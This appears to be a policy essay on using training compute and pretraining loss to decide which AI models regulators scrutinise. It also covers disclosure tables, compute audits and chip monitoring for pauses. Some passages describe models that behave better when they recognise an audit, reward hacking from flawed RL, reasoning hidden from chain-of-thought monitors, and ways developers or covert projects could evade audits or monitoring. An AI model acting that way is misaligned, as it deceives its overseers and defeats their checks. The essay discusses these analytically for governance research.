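Models that one company builds on another's need a separate rule. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. R1's RL took about a fifth of the compute of V3's pretraining, so an outside company that turned V3 into a reasoning model the same way would have stayed below that limit. The rule makes sense for ordinary fine-tuning, but a fairly small amount of RL can change a model's abilities a great deal.

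Few people outside the companies see these numbers. EU developers have to document a model's training compute and parameter count for regulators, who can request the documents but have to protect trade secrets. The Act also provides for a public list of models with systemic risk, which would reveal at most that a model had crossed the threshold. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but neither document has to include a FLOP figure. The existing laws therefore do very little to help outsiders compare the training compute of Claude and GPT.

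### Where to draw the line

Anthropic described 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the American threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish argues that a rule based on 10²⁶ FLOP alone can miss very capable models, and that it has already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation.

McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and considers that reasonable. It would have this effect if Anthropic is more efficient. A rival that needs 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model of a given strength is already covered, but if Anthropic can train an equally strong model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would be covered only after the change.

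A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would still miss some strong models. DeepSeek V4 Flash used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pretraining and scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than GPT-5.2, OpenAI's best ordinary model at the end of 2025. Tuning for benchmarks may have raised its score, however, and its RL compute is unknown. The lower threshold would also go out of date. If better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed capability threefold each year, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of progress, or 15 months at Epoch AI's central estimate of sixfold.

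Regulators have to examine more models when the compute threshold is lower. Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Anthropic's proposal would cover fewer models because it applies only to large developers.

Heim and Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in 2024. They called compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but thought it was the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Compute is easy to measure, and a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A cloud provider can check it without learning how the model works. A threshold also spares small companies, since only rich ones can afford very large runs. For models above the threshold, regulators would then use tests to decide what precautions each one needs.

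Their argument that developers can't easily get around a compute threshold has held up less well. They reasoned that a developer who cut its compute would normally get a weaker and therefore less risky model. Distillation weakens that link, because a student can gain much of a teacher's ability with a small fraction of the teacher's compute. They advised leaving later training out of the count partly because it used little compute, which is no longer true of RL. Their practical objection to counting it still holds, because many companies fine-tune the same base model repeatedly and recalculating the total each time would be tedious.

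In a 2025 article on compute-based policy, written with authors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI also considered compute useful for picking out models to scrutinize, but doubted the usual method of summing FLOP. A simple sum counts an RL operation the same as a pretraining operation, though the RL operation may raise capability far more. Periodically adjusting the threshold wouldn't fix this, because nobody has a good account of how the different stages combine. Epoch AI suggested adding capability tests, or regulating whole companies instead of single models. It still expected the most capable models to come from the developers who spent the most on compute. Anthropic's statement doesn't refute this, because Anthropic is a very large spender, but it suggests that the strongest model need not come from the largest run.

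Although their thresholds differ, Heim and Koessler, Epoch AI, and McCandlish all want to use compute to select models for scrutiny and some other measure to determine what happens next.

### What each disclosure would test

Regulators mostly need to know whether a model's training compute is above a threshold, but explaining a capability gap between two developers' models takes more detail. The table lists eight things a developer could publish, the explanation each would test, and the result that would rule that explanation out. The opposite result would support it.

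| Disclosure | Explanation it tests | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | The better model took more compute | Equal totals, or a lower total for the better model |
| Compute for each stage | The better model had more RL | Equal RL compute |
| Active and total parameters, and training tokens | The weaker model is badly overtrained | Similar ratios of tokens to active parameters at similar sparsity |
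| Number format and chip hours | One total is wrong, or its operations were cheaper | Totals that fit the chip hours at normal utilisation, in the same format |
| Compute for teachers and synthetic data | One model learned much of its ability from a larger one | No teacher, or similar teachers on both sides |
| Compute for experiments | More research compute led to better methods | Equal spending on experiments over several years |
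| Loss on a shared test text | The better model had better pretraining | Equal loss, measured per character |
| Scores at fixed thinking budgets | The better model only thinks for longer | The same gap at every budget |

No disclosure in the table directly measures the quality of a developer's methods. Differences that the other explanations don't cover are attributed to methods and data, so each missing row makes methods and data look more or less important than they are.

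Token counts leave out the quality of the text, which can have an especially large effect. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of model recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text improved efficiency 12-fold, while better model recipes improved it only 3.7-fold. The experiments were tiny by commercial standards and relied on fairly easy tests, so the factors may differ at 10²⁶ FLOP. But if text quality matters nearly this much, two developers could report the same parameter and token counts and still have very different models.

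A shared test text would solve most of the problems with the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. Each developer would divide its model's total loss on the text by the number of characters instead of tokens, which removes the effect of the tokenizer. The text would have to be new to every model, so an independent organisation would need to write or collect it and keep it secret. Mowshowitz would initially accept figures that can't be compared across companies, because the trend within one company is already informative. That trend is enough to track a company's progress, but not to explain its lead over a rival.

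### An invented case

Suppose that companies A and B release models with equal scores, and that A used four times as much training compute. If they published everything in the next table, the disclosures would contradict the obvious interpretation that B trains models more efficiently.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 200 billion | 100 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 60 trillion | 20 trillion |
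| Pretraining compute | 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| RL compute | 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Total training compute | 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Training of a teacher model | none | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Best score, and tokens per task | 75% with 40,000 | 75% with 160,000 |
| Score with 40,000 tokens per task | 75% | 66% |

With only the totals, an outsider would conclude that B's methods are four times as efficient. The split by stage shows that the companies used equal compute for RL, so the whole difference comes from pretraining, where A used six times as much. If the two models are equally sparse, overtraining can't explain much of that difference, since A trained on 300 tokens per active parameter and B on 200.

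Counting the compute used to train B's teacher changes the comparison much more. With it included, B's model depended on 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost as much as A's. But attributing all of the teacher's training compute to one student overstates that student's share if B also sold access to the teacher or used it to train other models. In that case, a fair estimate of A's compute is between 1.1 and four times B's.

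The scores at a fixed budget show that the models weren't equally good. B's model needs four times as many tokens to match A's. Each token takes half as much compute because the model has half the active parameters, so B's model uses twice as much compute per answer. Part of its apparent training efficiency therefore came from generating more tokens when answering.

If B had used no teacher and had matched A at every budget, the factor of four would have been a real advantage in methods or data. The compute each company used for research would then matter, because if B had used five times as much as A on experiments, its lead in methods would still owe a lot to its chips.

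A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover both models, but a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover neither. A regulator who checked only the compute totals would not learn why the models score the same.

### What disclosure costs

Developers have a competitive reason to keep these details private. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that its redactions from METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish, like Pachocki, admitted that disclosure had a competitive downside but thought the subject important enough to justify it.

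Some rows of the table would help a rival more than others. A rival could learn little of use from a total rounded to the nearest factor of two. The split by stage would be more useful, because it would show whether a large investment in RL had been worthwhile. Details of the text and the training tasks would probably be the most valuable. A rival would learn almost nothing from scores at fixed budgets, which outsiders can already measure for any model whose users can set a limit.

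Independent evaluators could see the sensitive figures and publish only conclusions drawn from them. In its proposal for measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk teams. OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators, according to 机器之心. An evaluator with access to both companies could confirm, for example, that one company's flagship model took two to four times as much compute as the other's, without revealing either total.

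Someone also has to check the figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how an audit could cover all of a company's chips. The company would log every job's chip hours, chip type, time and owner, along with the code and data for research jobs. It would then classify the jobs and publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks. In the paper's example, research to improve capabilities takes 64% of the compute and serving customers takes 19%. An outside auditor would check the classification, and the public report would describe about 30 projects chosen at random from the work classified as not improving capabilities.

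Dean and Larsen estimate that a strict enough audit could keep the error to about 6%, even if the company tries to cheat. They worry most about companies that use chips outside the audit or classify capability research as something else. A company could do either without lying outright, so they want each report to deny both practices explicitly. They would also like the reports to carry legal liability.

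Such an audit would be partly useful for the row on experiments. The capability research category combines experiments, data generation and the training of new models, so the published share wouldn't show how much compute went into any one model. The underlying logs would show this, if the auditor could use them for that purpose.

### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve to propose a limit on training. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities once the loss on OpenAI's code reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Under his proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and wouldn't cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to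 the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. If the loss keeps falling by the 0.156 a year that METR found for 2026, it will reach 0.70 about two and a half months later and 0.68 after about four months.

For this purpose, loss has a clear advantage over training compute. If a company finds a method that gets the same result with a third of the compute, and keeps its FLOP count the same, its loss falls as if it had tripled the compute. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, of METR, who prefers loss to compute alone for this reason. Developers can also measure loss before RL begins, and it doesn't have a ceiling as benchmarks do.

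Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but raises three objections to using it as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't measure anything RL adds. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 is much stronger.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could add a second training objective, or train the model to produce text by some method other than predicting the next token, with little or no harm to the finished product. This would barely affect sales, because customers don't choose a model for its loss. But a company that wanted a lower score on a capability index would have to sell a worse model or lie about it.

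Davidmanheim is less worried about accidental distortion, and thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most plausible measures unless a company sabotages it. The main objection in the post is about fairness. Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers its loss per token, so Anthropic would appear to reach a fixed limit sooner. OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal and that the figures were easy to adjust. They are right that adjusting is easy, since it only requires counting characters. Sabotage is harder to prevent, and companies would have a motive for it if a limit put billions of dollars at stake.

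Kaplan's last objection is that limiting pretraining would push developers towards heavier RL on smaller models, which may be more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing the task, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed RL environments contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic also compared four models that went through the same later training. In an automated audit that scores misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, they ranked in order of the strength of their pretraining:

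| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it only weakly supports the objection. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit. The argument is also about the amount of RL, which the comparison doesn't vary.

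On the other side, Pachocki argues that safety monitoring gets harder as loss falls, because models can do more without writing out reasoning for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but replies that better pretraining also improves the models used as monitors. It is not known which effect is larger, and neither company has published data that would settle it.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has suggested that companies wait some days after training a new internal model before using it for capability research, so evaluators have time to test it.

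In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects to any limit on individual models, whether based on loss or capability, because a company that stops at the limit can keep accumulating better methods and would leap ahead as soon as the limit ended. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. This fits the evidence that final training runs use only a small part of companies' compute.

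### What low training compute means for monitoring chips

Some proposals for slowing AI development depend on governments knowing where advanced chips are. These chips are expensive, and large clusters of them are hard to hide. If training a dangerous model takes a huge cluster, inspectors can watch the few sites capable of it. A statement from Anthropic prompted a short debate on LessWrong about whether this kind of monitoring still works.

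backslashN thought the news was very bad for such agreements. One of them, Plan A, would make advances in training methods public, on the reasoning that only monitored clusters would be large enough to use them. If frontier models take less than 10²⁶ FLOP, clusters that nobody monitors may soon be large enough as well, if they aren't already. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had assumed, so that a pause couldn't last as long.

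At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H100s would take about ten months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a big project to hide, though only about a hundredth the size of the largest AI data centre. If the world paused for three years but kept publishing better methods that cut the compute needed threefold each year, the same model would then take 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could perform in three and a half months.

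Nesov replied more cautiously that the danger depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that a model at the level of Fable 5.0 would need about 10²⁶ FLOP even with the newest methods, and that one at the level of Fable 5.2 would need more. A compute figure for the Fable models would therefore matter more to this debate than the statement about most Claude models does.

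A secret project would also have trouble finding good methods by itself, because the experiments needed to develop them take far more compute than the final training run. Under Plan A, the methods would be public, so the project could use them without running those experiments. Keeping the methods secret would make covert training harder, but it would also prevent other countries from seeing how close a rival was to a dangerous model.

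Low training compute most weakens agreements that rely on detecting single large training runs. Agreements that rely on tracking a country's or company's whole stock of chips are less affected, because research and running many copies of a model each require far more chips than one training run. The 2023 US executive order, which is no longer in force, included both approaches. It required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on clusters above a certain computing capacity, whatever their use.
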